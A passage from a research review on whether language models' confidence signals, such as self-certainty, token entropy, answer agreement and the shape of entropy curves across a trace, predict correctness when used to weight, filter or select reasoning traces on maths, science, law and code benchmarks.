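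Choosing the answer whose traces have the highest average self-certainty works much worse. This rule scored 46.9% on MATH with 8 samples and 32.9% with 64, far below a randomly chosen trace, even though the single most self-certain trace was right 56.7% of the time. Averaging can favor a rare answer over a common one. Suppose 30 traces reach the right answer, with scores between 15 and 19 and an average of 17, and one trace reaches a wrong answer with a score of 18. The most confident trace is right, but the wrong answer has the higher average because it has no weaker traces to lower it. Drawing more samples makes such errors more likely to win, because it produces more one-off answers and only one of them has to beat the right answer's average.

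### Judging a trace by its least confident stretch

An average over a whole trace can also hide a short breakdown in the reasoning. If a trace of 20,000 tokens has a confidence of 17 except for a stretch of 2,048 tokens at 12, the average is still about 16.5. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore average confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and use the lowest window as the trace's score, which in this example is 12. They reason that repeated low-confidence tokens such as "wait" and "think again" often accompany a disruption that leads to errors. They measure confidence at each token with a version of self-certainty that covers only the most probable tokens.

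They use this score to filter traces as well as to weight votes. In the more aggressive setting, they keep only the most confident 10% of traces, about 51 out of 512, and hold a weighted vote among those. They tested five open-weight reasoning models on four mathematics contests (two years of AIME, plus BRUMO and HMMT), and tested three of the models on graduate-level science questions as well. For each problem, they generated a pool of 4,096 traces and drew 512 from it, repeating the draw 64 times.

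The table compares three ways of scoring a trace. Two columns give averages over all 23 combinations of model and question set, and the others show the effect of filtering in three cases.

| Score used | Average, weighting only | Average, top 10% kept | DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority voting) | 83.0 | – | 69.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 |
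| Whole-trace average | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 74.0 | 80.3 |
| Least confident window | 83.0 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 92.0 |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 75.7 | 88.9 |

Almost all of the gain comes from filtering. Weighting votes by the scores without filtering leaves the average within 0.2 points of majority voting. Filtering adds 0.9 to 1.5 points on average, but this combines large gains with large losses. In these three cases, filtering by the least confident window gains less than filtering by the whole-trace average when filtering helps, but loses much less when it hurts, so its main advantage may be smaller losses.

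On the four contests, Fu and colleagues ranked traces by the confidence of their least confident window and kept the top 10%. This improved accuracy in 12 of 20 settings, by up to 9.4 points, and lowered it in the other eight, by up to 4.7. They attribute the losses to problems on which the model is most confident in a wrong answer. Filtering then removes the less confident traces that had kept the right answer in the majority. Keeping the top 90% avoids most of this risk but raises accuracy by only 0.17 points on average.

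The method can also save computation. In the online version, the model first completes 16 traces, and their scores set a threshold. The program then stops any new trace as soon as one of its windows scores below the threshold, and it stops sampling altogether once one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B used 84.7% fewer tokens this way than with 512 full traces and scored 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for majority voting.

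Confidence accounts for only part of such savings. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, cutting off low-confidence traces saved about 30% of the tokens. Also stopping sampling once one answer held 95% of the weighted vote raised the saving to 67%. Since weighting barely changes the vote, this second rule essentially tests whether the traces agree.

### A test of 280 combinations

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports a much more negative result. In the study, eight models each attempted 1,171 problems eight times. The problems came from five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two with multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each count as two of the eight models, one with reasoning mode on and one with it off.

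Althoubi compared majority voting with seven weighted votes. Six used a single signal as the weight: a probe of the model's own judgment, token entropy, log-probability, trace length, agreement or the number of hedging words such as "maybe". The seventh combined all six signals and was fitted on one of the benchmarks. Testing the seven weighted votes with eight models on five benchmarks gave 280 combinations.

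Running 280 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 14 significant results by chance, so Althoubi applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold to keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%. For any result to be significant under this correction, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/280, or about 0.00018. It was 0.0161, so no weighted vote significantly beat majority voting in any combination.

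Weighting gained little because it rarely changed the outcome. The weighted and plain votes agreed on 64,566 of 65,576 problem–method pairs, or 98.5%. In the remaining 1,010, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right whenever the weighted vote was wrong in those 1,010 pairs, weighting produced a net gain of about 127 correct decisions, or 0.2 percentage points overall.

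### Models, statistics or methods?

The disagreement cannot be mainly due to different models, because both studies tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. When Fu and colleagues used whole-trace confidence only to weight votes on these models, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of majority voting on all five question sets. The two studies therefore agree when they apply the same kind of method to the same models.

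The main difference between weighting and filtering is that weighting keeps every trace in the vote and gives them all similar weights, while filtering sets the weight of most traces to zero. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on four models and four mathematics contests, with 512 traces per problem. Majority voting averaged 69.2%, weighting by whole-trace confidence averaged 69.8%, and a vote among the 10% of traces with the highest confidence near the end averaged 72.9%. For Gemma-3-27B, which Althoubi also used, weighting left the average at 35.0%. Filtering raised it to 40.0% but lowered the model's HMMT score from 20.0% to 13.3%.

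Althoubi's experiment could not have found this effect because it excluded methods that filter traces, as Althoubi acknowledges. With eight traces, it also had too few to keep only the top 10%. The number of traces seems to matter even when there are enough to filter. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 traces per question and found that confidence-based votes barely differed from majority voting unless they kept only the top 10% of traces. That filtering worked less well than in the original study, perhaps because it left about 13 traces to vote instead of 51. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) found a similarly small effect in agents that operate websites, with only ten candidates per step. The best variant of Fu and colleagues' method completed 43.8% of tasks, compared with 43.2% for majority voting.

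Small samples do not make weighting useless, however. Taubenfeld and colleagues found gains with five or ten traces, after stretching the differences between the weights. They turn each confidence score c into a weight proportional to

exp(c / T)

where a small T exaggerates small differences and a large T brings the rule back to majority voting. Applied to the six self-certainty scores for the glasses problem with T = 1, this rule picks the right answer, 64, which the raw scores did not. They tuned T for each model and confidence measure on a tenth of the data. For P(True), the model's rating of its own answer, this stretching increased the saving in traces from 32% to 46%.

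The gains in accuracy were still small. With ten traces, weighting votes by P(True) improved accuracy by 1.1% relative to majority voting, and weighting them by the average probability of the text improved it by 0.8%. The study could detect effects this small because it used about 17,000 questions and nine models, and tested the improvement across all configurations together.

Althoubi's tests had little chance of detecting such an effect. The 1,010 differing decisions average fewer than four per combination, and a combination would need at least 13, all favoring the weighted vote, to pass the corrected threshold. Most combinations could not have reached even the uncorrected 5% level, which is why only five did when chance would suggest 14, and why Althoubi describes the tests as conservative. The 1,010 decisions are not independent, because the seven methods reuse the same traces and the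 eight models answer the same problems. If they were independent, 56.3% would be clearly better than chance. The result is therefore good evidence that any gain from weighting eight traces is very small, but it does little to show that the gain is zero.

The positive results for filtering have a statistical weakness because each contest has only 30 problems, which makes one problem worth 3.3 points. DeepSeek-8B's improvement on AIME 2024, from 86.7% to 93.3%, means it solved 28 problems instead of 26. Repeating the draw 64 times shows that the result doesn't depend on which traces the program drew, but not that it would hold on other problems. A method with no real effect would improve at least 12 of 20 independent settings about a quarter of the time, and these settings are not independent, since five models share the same four contests. On the larger set of science questions, filtering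 by least confident window changed the three models' scores by −0.6, +1.7 and +0.5 points.

A model's training affects how much its confidence can improve a vote. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared two models with nearly the same single-attempt accuracy. One was trained with an ordinary verifiable reward, and the other with an additional reward for being more confident in right reasoning than in wrong reasoning. Confidence-weighted voting consistently helped the second model more. How a model is run can also reverse the meaning of a signal. When Althoubi fitted the combined score for Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the answer tokens counted in an answer's favor with the reasoning mode off and against it with the mode on.

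## Does the link hold on harder problems and in other subjects?

A model's confidence partly reflects how hard a problem is. In an appendix, Kang and colleagues grouped the MATH test problems by assigned difficulty level, from 1 to 5, and averaged the self-certainty of 64 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responses to each problem. The average generally fell as the level rose, for both right and wrong answers. A wrong answer to an easy problem can therefore have higher self-certainty than a right answer to a hard one. Kang and colleagues suggest using self-certainty to estimate difficulty with little computation.

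Agreement between traces also falls with difficulty. In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?*, Yeom, Park and colleagues (2026) sampled 40 traces per MATH training problem from each of four small models. Harder problems produced more distinct final answers, and so did problems the model got wrong. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple regression on the model's internal state after it reads the question, to predict the entropy of the 40 answers. On new problems, the predicted entropy also rose with difficulty. They used this prediction to decide how many traces to sample for each question. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 46.7% with this method, compared with 46.2% with 40 traces for every question, and used 68% fewer tokens.

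The probe makes its prediction before the model has written anything, so to that extent answer entropy depends on the question alone.

Confidence depends only partly on a problem's difficulty, though. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored each trace by the average probability of its least probable 10% of tokens and kept the most confident tenth of all traces. In a 500-problem sample from MATH, level 5 (the hardest) supplied 26.8% of the problems and 21.2% of the selected traces, while level 1 (the easiest) supplied 8.6% and 10.3%. If confidence had reflected difficulty level alone, nearly all the selected traces would have come from the two easiest levels.

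### When the link exists only between problems

A score that reflects only difficulty can have a high pooled AUROC, as Zhou and colleagues' two-problem example showed. Suppose a model writes 100 traces for easy problems, all with a self-certainty of 17, and gets 90 right. It then writes 100 for hard problems, all with a self-certainty of 14, and gets 20 right. The pooled AUROC is 0.85, but within each group it is 0.5.

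Training on this score would teach the model nothing about correctness. Zhao and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the average score for each problem, so all 200 traces would get a signal of zero.

Real scores vary slightly between attempts, which can make things worse because GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts at a hard problem score 13.9 and four score 14.1, their signals are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 10 and 18. When these small differences are unrelated to correctness, training still reinforces whatever causes them, such as a larger share of digits and formulas.

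Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found a link of this kind in real data. Qwen2.5-7B attempted each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times. The questions are graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics problems with four answer options. The confidence measure was the margin at the answer token, which is the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the most likely other letter. The table shows how much more often right traces had a margin above 10 nats than wrong ones did.

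| Comparison | Difference, right minus wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All questions pooled | +5.9 points | 1.6 to 9.9 |
| Within the same question | −1.4 points | −5.0 to 2.2 |

A margin of 10 nats means that the chosen letter is about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up. Even among traces that disagreed with the most common answer to their question, at least three quarters had a margin above 10 nats. Presumably the reasoning has usually settled on an option before the letter appears, so the letter is easy to predict whether or not the option is right. Averaging token entropy over the whole trace doesn't solve this. The mean trace length was 602 tokens, so the answer letter barely affected the average entropy, which Bahuguna concludes mostly measures fluency.

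These results come from one small model without reasoning training, and the interval doesn't rule out a weak link within questions. The selection tests on MATH and GSM8K showed some link in mathematics, and it also seems to hold on harder problems. Kang and colleagues tested Llama on LiveBench-Math, a set published after the model's release, where an arbitrary answer was right 17.7% of the time. The most self-certain of 32 answers was right 22.0% of the time. Selecting by perplexity did worse, getting 20.4% right with 8 answers and 18.3% with 32. The gain from self-certainty, 4.4 points, is smaller than the 7.6 points on MATH with 64 answers. Selection can help only on problems with both right and wrong attempts, and hard sets may have fewer of those, so the smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean a weaker link.

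### High agreement on wrong answers

An agreement reward differs between attempts at the same problem because it is higher for traces that reach the most common answer. It is higher for correct traces only when that answer is correct.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the answers, with 50 per question in each run. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The table gives the average agreement, how often the majority answer was right, and the rank correlation between agreement and a right majority answer, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

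| Model | GPQA: agreement | GPQA: majority right | GPQA: correlation | AIME: agreement | AIME: majority right | AIME: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 0.21 | 39% | 23% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 0.35 | 46% | 24% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain-of-thought prompt | 79% | 58% | 0.38 | 61% | 44% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.20 | 46% | 17% | 0.31 |

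All the correlations are positive, but none is strong. They are higher on AIME than on GPQA for every model, although the models did worse on AIME, so harder problems do not always weaken the link. The answer format may explain the difference. A GPQA question has only three wrong options, so wrong answers often agree, whereas an AIME problem has 999 possible wrong answers. Some of the agreement on GPQA also reflects where an option appears in the list. According to Althoubi, the majority answer's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when Ding shuffled the options.

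In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) observed a similar scattering of wrong answers on AIME. They restarted reasoning models from successive points in a single trace and collected the final answers. These answers often settled quickly on the right number when the model solved the problem, and often kept changing when it failed.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini answered the same questions in the second and fourth rows of the table. On GPQA, the larger model's answers were more consistent but not more often correct. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of its results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 62% and 36%. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran it. A smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence, so the problem extends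 beyond one company's models.

The 48% error rate may overstate the problem here, because it comes from prompts that didn't specifically ask for chain-of-thought reasoning. With a chain-of-thought prompt, 28% of GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers on GPQA were wrong, compared with 39% on the same questions without one. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also found that the accuracy of high-agreement answers on GPQA and AIME varied from 42% to 83%.

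Bahuguna did use chain-of-thought reasoning, with two smaller models, and the results were no better. On the questions where Qwen2.5-7B's answers agreed most, its most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama-3-8B's was right 28.6% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing and below its accuracy on the questions where its answers agreed least. Bahuguna found no mechanism that explains this.

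Majority voting among 64 traces was less likely than a single trace to give the right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This can happen because voting over enough traces almost always selects the most common answer. Suppose 15% of traces reach the right answer on each of two questions, where a wrong answer is more common, and 60% do on a third. A single trace is right 30% of the time on average. With enough votes, accuracy approaches zero on the first two questions and 100% on the third, for an average of 33%.

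A reward for agreeing with the majority would also push the model towards the wrong answer on two of these three questions. The harm from voting also differed between subjects. Voting lowered Qwen's accuracy on 66.7% of the chemistry questions, 50.0% of the physics questions and 36.8% of the biology questions, although there were only 19 biology questions.

Agreement among traces cannot reveal an error that they all share. Althoubi and *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) both describe a 2025 study in which Tan and colleagues drew fifteen answers per question and isolated the cases where all fifteen were wrong in the same way. Althoubi gives an AUROC of 0.46 for detecting these errors by the spread of meanings among the answers, against 0.88 for other errors. A value near or below 0.5 is expected, because the answers in these cases have no spread and correct answers cannot have less.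 Tan and colleagues found that these errors were no rarer in larger models and were sometimes more common.

### From arithmetic to law

Pathak and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on six sets of questions and found that the link between confidence and correctness can be strong, almost absent or reversed. Right and wrong traces had clearly different confidence when a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The two distributions were nearly the same for Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA. Wrong traces were more confident on average than right ones when Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered the simple arithmetic word problems of SVAMP.

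These three cases differ in both model and subject, so they cannot show that the subject causes the difference. Still, difficulty cannot be the only explanation, because the link reverses on SVAMP, whose problems are among the easiest. The choice of measure probably matters too. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tracked the entropy of a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model's answers instead of its token probabilities, and found a strongly positive alignment coefficient on SVAMP.

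The models also differ in their averages over all six sets, which include commonsense questions and algebra. If confidence tracks correctness, accuracy should rise as the selection narrows from the most confident half of the traces to the most confident tenth.

| Model | Accuracy, top 50% | Accuracy, top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 74.6 | 77.1 |
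| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.8 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8 | 64.5 |
| Phi-4 | 49.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.6 | 49.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 24.7 | 15.1 |

Accuracy rose for six models and fell for three. The study pooled traces from different problems within each set, so confidence could track correctness just by being higher on problems the model tends to get right. For those three models, even this easier kind of link was missing or reversed at the top of the confidence range.

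Pathak and colleagues focused mainly on the quality of the reasoning, which GPT-4o-mini graded from 0 to 100 for faithfulness, coherence, usefulness and factual accuracy. Phi-4-Reasoning and the distilled 7B model had similar accuracy on their most confident tenth of answers, but Phi-4-Reasoning's grade for them was 69.7 and the 7B model's was 88.5. Phi-4-Reasoning's grade ranged from 84.5 on GSM8K to 33.4 on commonsense questions. Phi-4-Reasoning often solved the problem and then kept repeating itself, which raised its confidence. Rewarding confidence could therefore reinforce poor reasoning even when the final answer is right.

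The researchers say that the models whose reasoning grades improved with narrower selection had all been trained with reinforcement learning, though they call this only suggestive. The two distilled DeepSeek models also improved, but they are poor evidence for a link with reinforcement learning because they were themselves trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to law and to multi-step reasoning in ordinary language. They tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained partly with reinforcement learning, and an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Token confidence in the table is the measure used by Fu and colleagues, divided by 8 and capped at 1. To measure step consistency, Gani, Meskin and colleagues restarted the model before individual steps of its trace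 and counted how often the new text was consistent with the original step.

| Question set | 8B: % right | 8B: token confidence | 8B: step consistency | QwQ: % right | QwQ: token confidence | QwQ: step consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 62.8 | 0.909 | 0.734 | 86.9 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
| LegalBench (law) | 76.2 | 0.674 | 0.746 | 82.3 | 0.737 | 0.809 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 63.9 | 0.680 | 0.612 | 65.3 | 0.665 | 0.806 |
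| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 40.4 | 0.843 | 0.663 | 46.7 | 0.668 | 0.699 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 6.3 | 0.726 | 0.653 | 11.2 | 0.607 | 0.700 |

The 8B model's token confidence was lowest on the legal questions, where it was most accurate, and higher on Humanity's Last Exam, where it was wrong 94% of the time. Its confidence was highest on AIME, perhaps because mathematical text contains many predictable digits and symbols. QwQ's token confidence followed its accuracy more closely, and the two ranked only MuSR and SuperGPQA slightly differently. But its step consistency fell only from 0.787 to 0.700 as its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 11.2%, so most steps of a wrong trace can evidently be as repeatable as those of a right one.

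These scores are not probabilities of being right, so a score of 0.726 beside an accuracy of 6.3% is not a calibration error. The averages combine right and wrong traces, so they cannot show whether confidence separates the two within any subject. They do show that one confidence threshold would mean different things in different subjects. For example, a threshold of 0.7 is below the 8B model's average on the expert questions it almost always gets wrong and above its average on the legal questions it usually gets right.

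### Code, facts and open-ended writing

The evidence on code is encouraging but limited. On LiveCodeBench, choosing the most self-certain of 64 programs raised two models' scores by three to four points. On CRUXEval, where the model predicts a short program's output, Kang and colleagues found that the same rule raised Llama's accuracy from 42.9% to 45.8%. Both tests compare attempts at the same problem, but they cover only two models and short tasks. Pathak and colleagues leave code, tool use and longer tasks for future work.

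Researchers have studied factual questions more, but mostly with short answers, and the published AUROC values usually pool answers to different questions. The model also either recalls a fact or doesn't, so a long trace adds less than it does in mathematics. These results are therefore weak evidence of whether a confident chain of reasoning is sound.

There is hardly any evidence on whether the link holds for open-ended writing. Kang and colleagues describe self-certainty as suitable for open-ended tasks, but they tested it on programming, where running the code shows whether an answer is right. Essays and advice have no such test, and two good essays are rarely similar enough to count as the same answer in a vote. Researchers would need human ratings of several responses to the same request, and would have to check that the raters weren't just rewarding fluent, conventional prose, which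 a model also predicts most easily.

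## Does the course of confidence through a trace say more than its average?

Averaging confidence over a trace ignores order, so a trace in which confidence rises can get the same score as one in which it falls. Several studies have therefore plotted confidence against position in the trace and compared the curves for right and wrong answers. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues cite earlier work in which traces with falling entropy were much more likely to end in a right answer, but other results are more mixed.

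### Measuring confidence partway through

Recording token entropy as the model writes takes the least compute of any way to plot confidence through a trace, because the model generates no extra text. But token entropy measures confidence in the wording rather than in the answer.

Researchers measure confidence in the answer by interrupting the reasoning. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) cut traces at several points and added a sentence to end the thinking and introduce the final answer. They sampled eight continuations at each cut and calculated the entropy of the answers. For example, the entropy is 1.21 nats if the eight answers at an early cut split four, two, one and one, and 0.38 nats if seven of the eight agree at a later cut.

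Other studies let the model go on reasoning from the cut, so its answer can depend on steps it has yet to write, whereas a forced answer reflects only the reasoning so far. For free continuations, the martingale property also means that answer entropy cannot rise on average over the possible next steps. Some decline is therefore expected even when the model is heading for a wrong answer. This limit does not apply to forced answers, because the sentence added to force the answer changes the text that the model continues.

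Entropy doesn't depend on which answer holds the probability, so *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks the probability of each answer instead.

### Traces whose entropy never rises

*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) uses free continuations to separate the shape of the entropy curve from the size of its fall. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one trace for each of 300 GSM8K problems, averaging about five steps. Zhao cut each trace after every step and sampled five continuations of up to 150 tokens. Zhao estimates that this takes about 1,500 tokens per problem, compared with 235 for the trace alone.

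The total fall in answer entropy, from the first cut to the last, was almost unrelated to correctness (Spearman rank correlation −0.06). On average, entropy fell slightly further in wrong traces (0.68 nats) than in correct ones (0.59 nats). Zhao attributes this to some wrong traces converging quickly on a wrong answer. A simpler explanation may be that most traces end with little uncertainty, so the total fall is roughly the uncertainty at the start, which is probably higher on harder problems.

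The shape of the curve did predict correctness. Zhao called a trace monotone if its answer entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. Of the 300 traces, 221 were monotone, and 68.8% of those were right, compared with 46.8% of the rest. A system that answered only when the trace was monotone would answer 73.7% of the problems (its coverage), with accuracy 5.8 points above the model's overall 63.0%.

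Zhao describes entropy in these traces as falling at every step, but a trace also meets the rule if its entropy stays level. For example, a trace counts as monotone if all five continuations agree at every cut, even though its entropy never falls.

Larger runs with the same model showed that the number of rises matters as well:

| Rises in answer entropy | GSM8K: traces | GSM8K: % right | MATH-500: traces | MATH-500: % right |
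|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 898 | 93.2 | 135 | 63.7 |
| One | 302 | 86.4 | 173 | 43.4 |
| Two | 83 | 72.3 | 120 | 24.2 |
| Three or more | 36 | 63.9 | 72 | 9.7 |

Among traces with at least one rise, the size of the largest rise made no difference to accuracy. The pattern also held for a Mistral 7B model on GSM8K, where 72.3% of monotone traces were correct, compared with 37.6% of the others.

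The original 300-problem run looks unusual, however. Its accuracy was 63.0%, while the figures for the full GSM8K test set imply 89.5% overall, and random variation in the choice of problems cannot explain the difference. Something in the first run, such as the way the program read answers, probably reduced the number counted as correct. On the full set, keeping only monotone traces raises accuracy by 3.7 points at 68.1% coverage. Three further runs of 300 problems with other random seeds gave gaps between monotone and other traces of 5.2, 8.3 and 13.8 points, all well below the original 21.9.

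Agreement between complete traces also gave better results with fewer tokens. When Zhao sampled three full traces per problem and kept the 73.7% of problems with the most agreement, 70.6% of the answers were right, using 831 tokens per problem. Even ranking problems by trace length, shortest first, was competitive. It gained less at 73.7% coverage (2.6 points) but did about equally well when averaged over all levels of coverage.

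Longer traces have more steps at which entropy can rise, so fewer of them are monotone. The share was 81.2% among traces of three steps or fewer and 64.7% among those of six or more. Shape was still linked to correctness after a correction for length, and after another for agreement among three separate traces, which Zhao used as a proxy for difficulty. But three traces give only a coarse measure of difficulty. The study also had only one curve per problem, so it cannot show whether shape separates right from wrong attempts at the same problem, as a training reward would need to do.

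A second finding, that calibration error rises through a trace, does not show that traces become more overconfident as they go on. Zhao converted the average log-probability of each step into a confidence and found that the calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. But the conversion put every first-step confidence between 0.80 and 0.82, and the average hardly changed afterwards, so the error at each step is roughly 0.81 minus the accuracy of the traces that reach it. Few traces have eight steps, and those that do are less often right, which could account for the whole rise.

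### Steeper falls in token entropy

*InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked at token entropy instead. The researchers took about 2,500 mathematics problems from ProcessBench, a collection of model-written solutions whose steps people have labelled right or wrong. They ran the solutions through five models, from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, and averaged token entropy over each step.

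The change in entropy at a single step distinguished correct steps from first mistakes about as well as chance, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.53. Differences appeared only over whole solutions. For all five models on all four problem sets, token entropy declined through correct solutions and ended lower than in incorrect ones. The decline was weaker for the two Qwen3 models on two of the sets, and the researchers could not establish why.

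Wei and colleagues measured each of the five models' entropy on solutions that the model had not written. A model may become unsure after reading a mistake it would not have made, but may not after making one of its own.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, avoided this problem by measuring models on their own traces. On AIME 2024, the running average of token entropy fell more sharply in correct traces than in wrong ones. But they pooled traces from all the problems, so the correct traces presumably came mostly from easier problems and the wrong ones mostly from harder problems. They averaged the curves over 16 random samples from this pool, which smooths them but doesn't remove the difference in difficulty.

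Jiang and colleagues also describe correct traces as having more frequent and larger drops in entropy from one token to the next. But token entropy rises and falls throughout a trace, and in their later measurements on GSM8K, the rises and drops had nearly equal totals. A large total of drops therefore mostly indicates that entropy fluctuates a lot, rather than that it declines over the trace.

Both teams built training rewards from these patterns, but neither tested whether the slope of the curve helps predict correctness when its average is already known. Slope and average are hard to separate, because a curve that falls faster also has a lower average unless it starts higher. Wei and colleagues designed their score to capture a fast fall and a low ending, but it depends only on the curve's average whenever entropy falls steadily.

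*REWIND* (2026) makes the most direct comparison available between the average and features of the curve. It uses 20 responses to each MATH-500 question and scores each response by its mean token entropy, its highest token entropy and its largest rise in entropy between neighbouring tokens. The mean separated right from wrong responses best, with an AUROC of 0.746, though the other two scores are crude because each depends on one position in the trace. In 88% of the questions with both right and wrong responses, the wrong ones had higher mean entropy on average. That figure compares averages over several responses, so the mean would rank a single pair correctly less often.

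### Confidence that arrives too early

A model can also be confident in an answer before it has done the reasoning to support it. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, cut traces at eleven evenly spaced points, from before the first token to the end, and forced answers at each. They measured confidence as the share of forced answers that matched the model's eventual answer. They called a trace progressively confident if that share had a rank correlation of at least 0.4 with position, and prematurely confident otherwise. Because a rank correlation ignores the size of changes, a steady rise from 90% to 100% would count as progressive.

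The study tested two 32B models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and used OpenAI's o3-mini to check each trace for logical flaws. On commonsense questions, prematurely confident traces averaged 0.47 flaws and progressive ones 0.17. On law-school admission questions, the averages were 5.84 and 4.36. The differences were small on graduate-level science (2.78 and 2.50) and on multi-step reasoning in ordinary language (1.14 and 1.05).

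These flaws are in the reasoning, and they can occur whether the answer is right or wrong. On the multi-step questions, 67.2% of right answers had at least one flaw in their reasoning, and 18.7% of wrong answers had none. Early confidence was still linked to flaws when only right answers were counted. On the commonsense questions, with a slightly stricter threshold, 12.5% of prematurely confident right answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 3.7% of progressive ones.

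The count depends on the judgment of another language model, o3-mini. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, agreed with o3-mini on whether a commonsense trace had any flaw in 83.8% of cases, and its judgments showed the same overall pattern. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the trace's reasoning, but the example Gai and colleagues give is doubtful. The question is which idea a man might *not* like. According to the trace, he would probably favour option D, and the final answer is A, which seems consistent.

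A trace whose sampled answers agree from beginning to end counts as monotone in Zhao's test, which predicts a right answer, and as prematurely confident in Gai and colleagues' test, which predicts flawed reasoning. Both predictions can be true of the same trace, because a model that can answer an easy question without written reasoning can still be right when that reasoning is careless. This may also be why early confidence became more common with size across three Qwen3 base models in chemistry, since larger models can probably answer more of the questions without written reasoning.

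### Studies that find no difference, or the reverse

Feng and colleagues plotted forced-answer entropy for DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-8B on American competition mathematics. Entropy fell in much the same way at every level of difficulty and ended low whether the answer was right or wrong. Similarly, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that when Qwen3-VL-8B answered mathematics questions that included pictures, the probability of its eventual answer rose at almost the same rate in right and wrong traces.

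Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *THINKROUTER*, tested Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and on short programming tasks. They counted the positions in each trace where the most probable next token had a probability below some threshold. In most cases, traces that ended in a wrong answer had fewer of these low-confidence positions than traces that ended in a right one. The difference was clearest for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9.

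Feng and colleagues appear to disagree with Wei and Jiang because the studies measured different things. A forced answer at the end of a trace is easy to predict whether or not it is right, like the answer letters in Bahuguna's study, but token entropy over the reasoning itself need not end low. The forced-answer results are also consistent with Zhao, who likewise found the total fall in entropy uninformative. If entropy rises at different points in different wrong traces, averaging the curves largely hides those rises.

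The same explanation doesn't work for the reversal. Xu and colleagues used the probability of the top token, which generally moves with token entropy, so switching measures should not reverse the result.

The choice of model cannot be the whole explanation either. *From Stories to Features* (2026) also studied Qwen3-8B, but measured uncertainty from the model's internal states. Right and wrong traces started with similar uncertainty, but the right ones then stayed less uncertain and shifted sharply towards confidence near the end, while the wrong ones stayed uncertain throughout.

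The benchmarks also overlap, though not completely. *From Stories to Features* used GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. Wei and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solves 52% of GPQA Diamond and 91% of MATH-500. If the study pooled the two sets, about four fifths of its correct traces would be mathematics and two thirds of its incorrect ones science, so part of the difference it found could come from the subject matter. The token-entropy studies that favour low entropy also all used mathematics, so the pattern could differ in science and programming.

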